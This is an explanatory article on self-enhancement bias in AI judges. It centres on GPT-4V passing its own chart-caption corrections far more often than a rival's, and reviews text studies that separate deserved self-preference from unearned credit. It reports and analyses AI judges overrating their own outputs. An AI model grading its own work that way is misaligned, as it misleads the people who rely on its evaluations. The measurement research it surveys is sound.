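# Self-enhancement bias when a multimodal model grades its own outputs

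## What it means for a model to grade its own caption

Self-enhancement bias is the tendency of an AI model to rate its own output higher than it deserves. Researchers began to study it when developers started using AI models as graders, which can rate answers faster and more cheaply than people. Sometimes a model grades its own work. With image captions, a model looks at a picture, writes a sentence about it, and is later shown both again and asked whether the sentence is accurate. The same model is then both the generator, which writes the caption, and the judge, which grades it.

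### How a caption comes to contain something false

A vision-language model (also called an LVLM, VLM or MLLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists its components as a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder. The encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. The projector converts those lists into the form the decoder uses for words, and the decoder writes the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the instruction and the caption so far.

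That last dependence is a plausible source of error. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the picture, and find that hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption. One explanation they offer is that the model starts to infer further objects from those it has already mentioned. For example, a model that has named a plate and a fork may then name a knife, whether or not the picture shows one.

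Invented objects are the simplest kind of caption error. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also lists wrong attributes (number, colour, position) and unsupported inferences about the scene, such as a mood that nothing in the picture shows. For chart captions, *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sorts errors into wrong values, wrong labels, wrong trends, wrong magnitudes (such as calling a gentle rise "sharp"), nonsense, and out-of-context claims about things the chart does not contain.

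The same paper counts a caption as factual only if every sentence in it is free of such errors. Human annotators found errors in about half of the sentences (2,762 of 5,323) but in 82% of the captions (974 of 1,187), since a single faulty sentence makes the whole caption nonfactual. The standard does not require completeness, so a caption that leaves out most of the picture can still be factual, and a model could avoid all errors by writing nothing.

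### Why models do the grading

In an invented example, a photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a green sofa next to a grey cushion. A model writes the caption "A brown dog sleeps on a green sofa beside a grey cat," although there is no cat in the photograph.

The older way to grade this caption is to compare it with a reference, a caption that a person wrote for the same picture. Suppose the reference is "A brown dog sleeps on a green sofa beside a grey cushion." The false caption matches 11 of its 12 words. If another model wrote "The hound is napping on the couch, next to a pillow," its caption would be true but would share only two words with the reference. A metric that counts shared words would score the false caption much higher.

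Real metrics of this kind, such as BLEU and CIDEr, count and weight short runs of words, but they don't use the image, as Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) point out in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*. Exact matching works for multiple-choice answers but fails for paragraph-long captions, because a scene can be described in detail in so many valid ways that two good descriptions may have few words in common, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *CapProbe*.

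A person can see at once that the cat is missing, but human grading is slow and expensive. Vision-language models became the substitute because they can take the picture as input too. *CapProbe* also lists known weaknesses of model graders, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and a bias toward long or fluent text, whether or not it is accurate.

### The grading formats

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) represents the judge as a function, f(Q, I, R) = y, where Q is the instruction given to the generator, I is the image, R is the response, and y is a score, for instance from 1 to 10. This is single-output scoring. For the dog caption, a judge that gives partial credit might return 8, while a judge that must answer yes or no to "Is this caption factual?" should return no. The pass rate is the share of captions that receive a yes.

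In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses, sometimes with the option of a tie. Given the cat caption and the hound caption, it should pick the hound caption.

Either format can include references or leave them out. With a human-written caption in the prompt, the judge can detect that the model's caption says "cat" where the person wrote "cushion". In reference-free grading, the judge can check the caption only against the picture, so nothing in the prompt can contradict its own reading of the picture. References are not always a neutral check, though. *CapProbe* notes that the reference captions in model-based scoring often come from GPT-style models, which makes the scoring circular.

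*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-offs between pairwise comparison and single scores for text. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of models, so 6 models make 15 pairs and 12 make 66. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they may miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge changes.

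Early multimodal judges were noticeably better at comparing two responses to an image than at scoring one response alone. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time, agreed with human annotators on 77% of pairs when ties were excluded, but its single scores had an average correlation of only 0.49 with theirs. Google's Gemini gave most responses about 4 out of 5 and hardly ever gave a 1 or a 2. When a judge scores nearly every response this way, a 4 for its own response is easy to mistake for favouritism but is not evidence of it.

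Researchers often use Kendall's tau to measure how well a judge's ranking of captions agrees with a human ranking. It is the number of caption pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means they have little relation to each other.

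On one standard set of photographs with expert ratings, Sarto and colleagues report a tau of 0.31 for BLEU, 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.53 for FLEUR, a reference-free judge built on a vision-language model. Adding references to FLEUR did not help on this set (0.52). Charts are much harder to judge. In a chart study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4V had a tau of 0.157 against human raters when it judged captions written by itself and Google's Bard.

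Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if a judge adds ten points to every caption. If the judge adds the points only to its own captions, tau will usually fall on a mixed set, because some of them will then rank above better captions. On a set of only the judge's own captions, tau will not change. A judge could therefore rank its own captions sensibly and still pass far too many of them.

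### Written, corrected, or written by a relative

"Its own caption" can mean several things. In the plainest case the judge wrote the whole text from the picture.

It is less clear whether a corrected caption counts as the model's own. In the chart study's correction task, a model receives a chart and a caption that may contain errors. It must fix any errors with as few edits as possible, and return the caption unchanged if it is already correct. Most of the words in a corrected caption may therefore come from another model, while the corrector contributes a few edits and the decision to leave the rest alone. If the same model then judges the caption to be factual, it is in effect repeating a judgment it has already made.

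A judge may also score a text differently merely because the prompt reveals that the text was revised. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) catalogues twelve biases of text judges and lists this "refinement-aware" bias separately from self-enhancement. In its illustration, a refined answer gets 7 points on its own and 8 when the judge also sees the original. A self-correction experiment that shows the judge both versions could easily measure the two biases together.

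A judge may also favour text by a model that shares its ancestry, components or training data, which is called family bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured this bias for text. The experiments used one model to generate training data for a "student" model, then measured how far a judge favoured the student related to it. The average favouritism score was 23.6% when the judge itself had generated the data, 19.3% when the data came from a model descended from the judge and the student had trained on the same instructions, 8.9% when the generator was from the same series as the judge, and 2.8% when it was from the same family but a different series. The bias weakens as the models become less closely related, but it extends beyond the judge's own text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies the family effect alone, because no judge ever scores its own output and any remaining favouritism must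 come from some other connection.

### Self-preference and self-enhancement bias

In the dog example, model A wrote the hound caption and model B wrote the cat caption. If A judges the two and picks its own, it shows self-preference, but its choice is correct, and any careful person would have made the same one. B would also show self-preference if it picked the cat caption, but that choice would be wrong.

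Self-enhancement bias is only the undeserved part of a model's preference for its own outputs. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) call the deserved part "recognized merit" and the undeserved part "unearned credit". In their extreme example, a model that beats a much weaker rival every time may be right to prefer its own answer 100% of the time, but a study that reported only how often it did so would make it look biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, make the same distinction between "legitimate" and "harmful" self-preference. Both papers express the distinction in formulas.

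*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against earlier work that only asked a model to compare its own output with another's. The objection seems correct to me, and it means that nobody can establish the bias by looking at the judge alone. Establishing it also requires a gold judgment, which stands in for the true quality of the output and can come from human raters, a checkable answer or a panel of unrelated models.

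A judge can show this bias even when it ranks its own work low, for example by placing its answer fourth when other judges place it sixth. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first.

### Where the name comes from

Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "self-enhancement bias" to AI research in 2023, borrowing it from social psychology. They cite a 1986 article by Jonathon Brown on self-enhancement in people's judgments of themselves and others. They studied whether a chatbot could replace human raters of other chatbots, and their study did not involve images.

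The researchers wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. Six models answered them. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 also judged pairs. For each judge, the researchers calculated how often each model won, excluding ties, and compared those win rates with the ones from the human votes.

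GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate than humans gave it. For Claude-v1 the figure was 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

The researchers said that the study could not determine whether the models had a self-enhancement bias, because the data were limited and the differences small. One reason for doubt is that the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. A judge whose preferences differ from those of the human raters will favour any model that fits them, and its own answers may be among those that do. One such preference could well be for longer answers. In another test in the same paper, the researchers padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that was already there, and both Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time. A clean experiment would be to rewrite an answer in another model's style and see whether the verdict changes,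 but the researchers saw no easy way to do that without also changing the answer's quality.

The MT-bench paper recommended using models as judges and treated self-enhancement bias as a caveat. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of votes, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) later reanalysed the published votes and reported a "slight bias" of GPT-4 towards its own model, but this adds little independent support because the votes were the same.

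Many later papers use the term "self-enhancement bias", but not all do, and its meaning varies. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats it as a synonym for self-preference, while *MLLM-as-a-Judge* uses "egocentric bias". All three of the 2023 judges are long out of date, and their percentages are of historical interest only. Research on the question had extended to images by the end of 2023, when GPT-4V graded chart captions that it had itself corrected.

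## GPT-4V grading the chart captions it had corrected

The chart study by Huang and colleagues, released in December 2023, was mainly about how often models misdescribe charts and how to repair the descriptions. It produced evidence on self-grading as a by-product, because GPT-4V was both one of several systems that corrected captions and one of the judges. GPT-4V passed its own corrections far more often than a rival system's, while the other judges and a small group of human raters tended to favour the rival's.

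### The captions and their errors

The researchers named their dataset CHOCOLATE. They took charts from two existing collections, VisText and the Pew Research Center part of Chart-to-Text, and gathered the 1,187 captions from six captioning systems, a little under 200 from each. They divided the captions into three splits by type of generator:

- The vision-language split has captions by GPT-4V and by Bard, Google's chatbot before the company moved it to Gemini. Both worked directly from the chart image.
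- The pipeline split has captions by GPT-4 working from a table. DePlot, a small model that does nothing but turn charts into tables, supplied the table.
- The fine-tuned split has captions by ChartT5, MatCha and UniChart, which are smaller models trained specifically on charts.

Seven annotators labelled the errors in every sentence.

| Split | Captions | Sentences per caption | Sentences with an error | Factual captions |
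|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language | 395 | 7.5 | 43% | 74 (18.7%) |
| Pipeline | 196 | 5.0 | 48% | 27 (13.8%) |
| Fine-tuned | 596 | 2.3 | 74% | 112 (18.8%) |

GPT-4V and Bard got many more of their sentences right than the fine-tuned models did. But their captions were about three times as long, which gave them more chances to make a mistake, and the share of captions without any error was almost the same.

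To illustrate the error types, suppose a line chart shows a city's bus fare rising slowly from $2.00 in 2010 to $2.40 in 2020. A caption that gives the 2020 fare as $2.90 has a value error, and one that calls it the train fare has a label error. "The fare fell" is a trend error. "The fare soared" gets the direction right but is a magnitude error. "The fare rose because fuel became more expensive" is an out-of-context error, since the chart contains nothing about fuel. A string of words with no clear meaning is a nonsense error. One sentence can have several of these errors.

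Out-of-context errors often sound reasonable. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a later test of 13 open vision-language judges on charts, gives the example of a caption that correctly describes growth in the number of American casinos but adds causes the chart does not show.

A judge can catch nonsense from a caption's text alone, but to catch a value error it has to trace a point or the top of a bar to the axis and estimate a number, and GPT-4V was very bad at that.

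### Two ways to correct a caption

GPT-4V corrected each caption in one step, from the chart and the caption.

The rival system, C2TFEC, first uses a chart-to-table model built on UniChart to convert the chart into a plain-text table. GPT-4 then compares the caption with the table and rewrites whatever conflicts with it. For the bus fares, the table would have a row for 2020 with the value 2.40, and GPT-4 would change "$2.90" to "$2.40". A person can inspect the table and see why the text changed. The weakness is that GPT-4 relies on the table being correct. If the first model misreads the last point as 2.60, GPT-4 will replace a correct "$2.40" with "$2.60".

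Huang and colleagues had good reason to use a separate model to read the charts. When they tested whether GPT-4V could recover data tables from charts, it scored only 10.44 out of 100. A model this poor at reading values can't reliably correct or judge them.

Newer models are much better at extracting numbers from charts. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested how accurately nine models from 2025 and 2026 did this on six types of chart. The models scored between 79.1% and 96.0%, against 74.3% for DePlot. These scores are not comparable with GPT-4V's 10.44 because the metric and the charts are different. The test was also lenient. It used synthetic charts, accepted any number within 5% of the true value, and ignored which series a number belonged to. A model could therefore swap two lines on a chart and still get full marks, although a caption based on that reading would be false.

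He, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* that current models reliably reproduce the rows and columns of the underlying table but struggle to recover precise values when the chart has no data labels. They interviewed five people who regularly extract data from charts, one of whom described a model that often repeated a single value in several consecutive cells. The interviewees could easily notice when data was missing from a table but could not tell whether the values in it were right, and a person who checks a caption by eye has much the same difficulty.

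### GPT-4V's verdicts

As a judge, GPT-4V received a chart and one caption and answered yes or no to whether the caption was factual. Because this is single-output scoring, GPT-4V never chose between its own correction and C2TFEC's, and its preference appears only in the pass rates.

| Split | Pass rate, GPT-4V's corrections | Pass rate, C2TFEC's corrections | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language | 61.34% | 35.96% | 25.4 |
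| Pipeline | 52.35% | 39.29% | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 74.79% | 55.56% | 19.2 |

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Even the smallest, on the pipeline split, is about 2.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a random fluctuation), and the other two are about seven times theirs.

GPT-4V also judged the uncorrected captions in the vision-language split and rated 50.89% of them factual. By its own verdicts, its corrections raised that share by about 10 points, while C2TFEC's lowered it by about 15. If those verdicts were right, leaving this split's captions alone would be better than correcting them with C2TFEC.

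### ChartVE, Bard and the human raters

The researchers built a judge of their own, ChartVE, which tests for visual entailment. A chart entails a sentence if the sentence must be true given what the chart shows. ChartVE is based on UniChart and takes a chart and a single sentence, together with the question of whether the image entails that sentence. Like any text generator, it assigns a number to each possible next word. The score uses only the numbers for "yes" (a) and "no" (b):

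p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If a and b are equal, p is 0.5. If a is larger by 1, p is about 0.73, and if a is larger by 3, p is about 0.95. For a longer caption, the user splits the text into sentences, scores each one and combines the scores. The method of combining them matters because, under the study's definition of a factual caption, one false sentence out of eight should make the whole caption non-factual, but it would lower an average only slightly.

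On the vision-language split, GPT-4V's corrections scored 33.30 on ChartVE, slightly below C2TFEC's 34.34. These scores can be used to rank the two systems, but comparing 33.30 with GPT-4V's pass rate of 61.34% doesn't show that ChartVE is about twice as strict, because ChartVE produces a probability rather than a verdict.

Bard also served as a judge. On the fine-tuned split it passed 76.55% of GPT-4V's corrections and 81.14% of C2TFEC's.

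Finally, human raters checked corrections for 30 charts from each split, and overall they too found C2TFEC the better corrector. Huang and colleagues took the contrast between GPT-4V and the other judges as a sign of self-enhancement bias.

### How well the evidence supports the charge of bias

The argument that GPT-4V favored its own corrections holds only if C2TFEC's were at least as good. If they were worse, GPT-4V was right to pass fewer of them. The argument therefore depends on how far the other judges can be trusted, and ChartVE's judgments are weak evidence for three reasons.

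ChartVE scored C2TFEC only 1.04 points higher over 395 captions, and a lead that small could easily be chance. It would be fairer to say that ChartVE's scores showed no clear difference between the two correctors. That would still conflict with the 25-point gap in GPT-4V's grades, but it would not show that C2TFEC was better.

Another problem is ChartVE's accuracy. Its Kendall's tau against the human annotators was only 0.178 on this split. Leaving ties aside, it ordered about 59 of every 100 pairs of captions the same way the humans did, compared with 50 by chance. GPT-4V's tau of 0.157 corresponds to about 58. Since ChartVE is barely more accurate than GPT-4V, it is odd to use its scores to overrule GPT-4V's.

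The last reason is that ChartVE and the model that reads charts for C2TFEC are both built on UniChart, and the same team trained them. They may well misread some charts in the same way, in which case ChartVE would approve false values that C2TFEC had inserted. ChartVE, which was supposed to be neutral, could therefore be biased too. With a lead of one point, a small bias would be enough to reverse the order.

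The low tau values may be partly due to GPT-4V's errors being harder to spot. In the fine-tuned split, the average nonfactual caption has 2.1 faulty sentences, and captions are only 2.3 sentences long, so a bad caption is usually bad throughout. In the vision-language split, the average nonfactual caption has about four faulty sentences out of seven or eight, mixed with true ones in the same fluent prose. A judge that relies on its general impression of a caption could do reasonably well on the fine-tuned models and fail on GPT-4V and Bard. Any such judge would give GPT-4V's text high marks, even if it had no part in writing it.

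The human check is better evidence than ChartVE, but it is small. With 30 captions per split, each caption moves a pass rate by 3.3 points, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points. Pooling the three splits gives 90 captions and a margin of about 10 points. This sample is large enough to detect that one corrector is much better than another, and it makes GPT-4V's low grades for C2TFEC hard to accept as accurate. But it is too small to show how many of the 25 points on the vision-language split were undeserved.

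### Whose score was in dispute

At first sight, GPT-4V did not give its own corrections inflated marks on the fine-tuned split, where Bard's verdicts are available for comparison. GPT-4V passed 74.79% of its own corrections and Bard passed 76.55% of them, so GPT-4V was, if anything, slightly stricter with its own work than an unrelated judge. The two judges differed more on C2TFEC, which GPT-4V passed 55.56% of the time and Bard 81.14%.

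These four numbers alone cannot settle which of two explanations is right. GPT-4V may have graded much more strictly than Bard in general and relaxed its standard only for its own corrections. In that case, the 55.56% reflects its usual standard and the 74.79% is inflated. Or the two judges may have been about equally strict, and GPT-4V penalized something specific in C2TFEC's corrections that Bard did not. GPT-4V ranks its own corrections higher under both explanations, but only the first involves extra credit for its own work.

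Bard is also an imperfect judge. Human annotators had found 18.8% of the original captions in this split factual, and Bard passed about four fifths of them after correction. Either the corrections worked remarkably well or Bard was far too lenient. If Bard accepted nearly every plausible caption, its agreement with GPT-4V about GPT-4V's corrections means little. Bard favored C2TFEC by 4.6 points, but that gap is just under twice its standard error, so the preference is uncertain too.

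GPT-4 wrote the final wording of every C2TFEC correction, and GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that takes images. If GPT-4V favoured text in the style of its own family, it should have rated both sets of corrections highly. The more important difference between the two systems is that GPT-4V took its numbers from its own reading of the chart, while C2TFEC took them from a UniChart-based model's table. If GPT-4V reads a bar as 45 when the true value is 42, it will leave "45" in a caption that it corrects, later pass that caption, and reject C2TFEC's "42". It would then favour its own corrections even with no preference for its own text, because it misses the same error when correcting and when grading.

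That explanation is incomplete, however, because GPT-4V rejected 39% of its own corrections on the vision-language split, 48% on the pipeline split and 25% on the fine-tuned split. If it had removed every error it could see and then judged the result by the same reading of the chart, it should have passed nearly all of them. It may have missed errors while editing that it noticed when asked a direct yes-or-no question, introduced new errors, or read the chart differently from one request to the next. The rejections also show that GPT-4V did not approve its own work automatically.

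Bard also corrected captions and judged its own corrections, but it did not rank itself first. So not every self-grading model in the study showed the pattern, just as GPT-3.5 had been an exception among the text judges. Bard may still have been biased, since a judge can overrate its own work and still rank it below another model's.

### Captions before correction

The verdicts on uncorrected captions avoid some of these problems because human annotators had labelled every caption, so we don't need to rely on ChartVE, Bard or a sample of 30.

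GPT-4V passed 201 of the 395 captions in the vision-language split (50.89%), but the annotators found only 74 factual. Even if GPT-4V passed all 74, its other 127 passes (63%) went to captions with errors. It therefore passed at least 127 of the 321 captions it should have rejected, or about 40%.

This is strong evidence that GPT-4V was too lenient, but much weaker evidence that it favoured its own captions, since Bard wrote about half of the split. GPT-4V could have reached the same total of 201 by passing half of each model's captions, or nearly all of its own and almost none of Bard's. Detecting favouritism would require comparing each model's pass rate with the human labels for that model's captions.

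The other two splits offer a rough comparison because GPT-4V wrote none of their original captions. If its leniency were mostly due to authorship, its verdicts there should be closer to the human ones. After C2TFEC's corrections, GPT-4V's pass rate exceeded the human figure for the original captions by 17 points on the vision-language split, 26 on the pipeline split and 37 on the fine-tuned split. After GPT-4V's own corrections, the differences were 43, 39 and 56 points. With both correctors, the difference was largest on the fine-tuned split, where other models wrote all the original captions.

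Part of each of these differences must come from errors that the corrector fixed, so they don't measure bias alone. The fine-tuned captions are also the shortest, and it is easier to make a whole caption factual when it has only two sentences. Still, GPT-4V's leniency looks general, since nothing here suggests that it was limited to captions GPT-4V had originally written. Its preference for its own corrections over C2TFEC's is in addition to this general leniency.

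Pass rates also don't account for deletions, so a system can raise its pass rate by cutting every claim that looks doubtful. The instruction to make as few edits as possible discourages this, but a yes-or-no judge cannot penalise it when the prompt contains only the chart and the final text. A corrector that tends to cut numbers will leave fewer claims for the judge to reject than one that tends to replace them. A comparison of correctors should therefore report how much each one changed as well as how often the result passed.

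### What the researchers recommended

Huang and colleagues recommended against using a model to evaluate captions it had produced. The advice is sensible even if the bias was smaller than the pass rates suggest, because the choice of judge changed which corrector ranked first. GPT-4V's grades ranked GPT-4V first on all three splits, while the human check favored C2TFEC.

The study did not entirely follow this advice. Its main results table uses GPT-4V as the judge on one of the three splits, so on that split GPT-4V graded its own corrections against C2TFEC's. The researchers had no obviously better option, because no automatic judge they tested agreed closely with humans, and checking every corrected caption by hand would have meant repeating much of the original annotation for each corrector.

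OpenAI shut down gpt-4-vision-preview, the version of GPT-4V used in the study, on December 6, 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. Outside researchers can no longer ask it to judge Bard's captions separately from its own, or to grade C2TFEC's corrections with the true data table in the prompt. The CHOCOLATE captions and their human labels are still public, so anyone can run a newer judge on them and count how many false captions it passes.

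## Telling bias apart from better work

A gap like the one between the pass rates GPT-4V gave its own corrections and C2TFEC's can also reflect a real difference in quality. For example, in the recent paper *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, researchers asked ten models 30 times each to pick the 20 most useful elements for a story from a list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, the widest gap any model showed in its own favour. However, nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

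When a model scores its own outputs lower than others, the gap is just as hard to interpret. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points below the rest, which may only mean that they were worse.

To find how much of a score gap comes from bias, researchers have to control for the quality of the outputs. They developed and tested the methods below on text, not images.

### Questions with a known answer

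Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks that a program can mark: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of Python programming tasks. Eleven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

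If both answers are correct, the judge's choice depends on taste, and if both are wrong, there is no correct choice. The researchers therefore focused on questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On these questions, a judge that picks its own answer shows legitimate self-preference if the answer is correct and harmful self-preference if it is wrong.

The legitimate ratio is the share of a judge's votes for itself that are correct. The harmful propensity is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is the wrong one. Suppose a judge is right and its rival wrong on 90 questions, and the reverse on 10. The judge votes for itself on 88 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. Its legitimate ratio is 88 out of 96, or 92%, and its harmful propensity is 8 out of 10, or 80%. So a judge can be right nearly every time it votes for itself and still miss most of its own mistakes.

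The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family.

| Judge | Legitimate ratio, mathematics | Harmful propensity, mathematics | Harmful propensity, knowledge | Harmful propensity, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9% | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
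| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Models that solved more problems were also better judges. The correlation between the two skills was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on the knowledge questions and 0.90 in programming. The better solvers also voted for their own answers more often, and those votes were usually correct.

Chen, Wei and colleagues also concluded that stronger models are more prone to harmful self-preference on the questions they get wrong. In this table, that holds for Qwen on all three tasks, for Llama only on the knowledge questions (apart from a tiny rise in mathematics), and for Gemma only in mathematics.

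The 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B is also less reliable than it looks, because a strong model gives few wrong answers to study. When Roytburg and colleagues later reproduced the experiment, they had only 20 wrong answers from this model in mathematics. The figure is an unweighted average over seven rival models. The propensity was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small.

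Reasoning before the verdict seemed to help. Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong mathematics answer 56.9% of the time when it had to give a verdict at once, and 19.3% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### Gold judgments and the DBG score

Captions and essays usually have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel of three unrelated models instead: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives the same answers. (The letters stand for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge.)

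In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points and, if anything, it underrated its own answers. Llama as judge gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing the two models' judgments without the panel would have suggested that Qwen was slightly biased toward itself.

The researchers compared the panel's judgments with people's on 100 pairs of answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. The larger model's win rate was 66% with the panel and 63% with people, but the panel and people agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. The panel's overall win rates are therefore more trustworthy than its verdicts on individual pairs.

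The reasoning behind the score starts from a standard model of paired choices. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and let b be the extra credit the judge gives itself. The probability that it picks its own answer is then

P = σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), and the DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) over all questions.

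The same bias can produce very different scores. If the two answers are equally good (δ = 0) and b is 0.5, the probability rises from 50% to 62.2%, or 12.2 points. If the judge's answer is much better (δ = 3), the same b raises the probability only from 95.3% to 97.1%, or 1.8 points. The reasoning model QwQ-32B had a DBG score of only 0.6 points, but the panel had already given its answers a win rate of 92.4%, so the score could not have exceeded 7.6. DBG scores are therefore safest to compare between judges whose answers differed in quality from their rivals' by about the same amount.

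With that caution, the main result was that larger models scored closer to zero. When versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B that had not been trained to follow instructions judged each other's answers against their own, the 8B model scored 21.6 and the 70B model scored 0.4. Among Qwen2.5 models compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the half-billion-parameter model scored 41.7 and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1.

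This result and the finding that harmful self-preference grows with model strength can both hold, because the two measures cover different cases. The harmful propensity covers only the cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong, while the DBG score covers all cases, and strong models are wrong less often.

### When a bad judge looks like a biased one

The smallest models may also score very high because they can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, but it picks winners at random. It will give itself a win rate of about 50%, for a DBG score of about 42 points, even though it doesn't favour its own answers. If its answers deserved to win 92% of the time, picking at random would give a score of about −42, which would look like bias against its own answers.

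Lin (2024), in *SALIERI*, a master's thesis from National Taiwan University, found the same problem in single-output scoring, the format of the chart study. Lin measures quality relative to the average of a few standard models and assumes that a judge can detect only a proportion λ of it. A perfect judge has a λ of 1 and a random one has a λ of 0. The usual measure of bias, the judge's score for itself minus a reference score, then becomes

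apparent bias = true bias − (1 − λ) × true quality

If a model's answers are 2 points below the standard and it detects only 40% of that difference when grading, it will appear to overrate itself by 1.2 points even if its true bias is zero.

Lin tested this by deliberately making answers worse. In one experiment, the bad summaries were emotional comments that left out every detail of the article. Llama 2 7B judged the summaries, and GPT-4 supplied the reference scores. The judge's apparent bias towards its own summaries rose from 0.32 for the normal ones to 2.88 for the bad ones. For other models' summaries, it rose nearly as much, from 0.12 to 2.57. Most of what looked like self-enhancement was therefore a failure to recognise bad summaries, whoever had written them.

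Lin corrects the measure by subtracting the judge's apparent bias on outside answers of similar quality. For Llama 2 7B, this reduced the difference in measured bias between normal and bad summaries from 2.55 to 0.75, so the measure still depends on quality, but much less.

### Other models' wrong answers as a baseline

Roytburg and colleagues applied a similar idea to pairwise comparison on a much larger scale. They first split a judge's bias into two parts:

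Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

- Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is truly better than the rival's.
- ILSP, illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- LSP, legitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its answer is better.

The first product is the unearned credit the judge gives itself, and the second is the missing credit, which it earned but did not give itself. If Acc is 0.5, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9, the unearned credit is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the missing credit is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the bias is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The judge gives itself 65% of the votes when it deserves 50%.

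This total is essentially the DBG score, in which opposite errors can cancel out. If LSP were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the missing credit would also be 0.20 and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would be wrong 40% of the time in both directions. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

An ILSP of 0.4 does not prove favouritism, because the judge might vote for another model's wrong answer just as often. To find out, the researchers take a question that the judge got wrong and replace its answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival. The judge then compares this stand-in with the rival's answer. If it votes for the stand-in with probability 0.35, only the remaining 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 could come from self-preference. The researchers call this comparison the evaluator quality baseline.

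They reproduced four earlier studies with the baseline added, using 16 models and 9 datasets. Two of the four were the studies by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The others were the original self-recognition experiments on news summaries and a study that disguised authorship. Some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own losing answer | Excess over others' losing answers |
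|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

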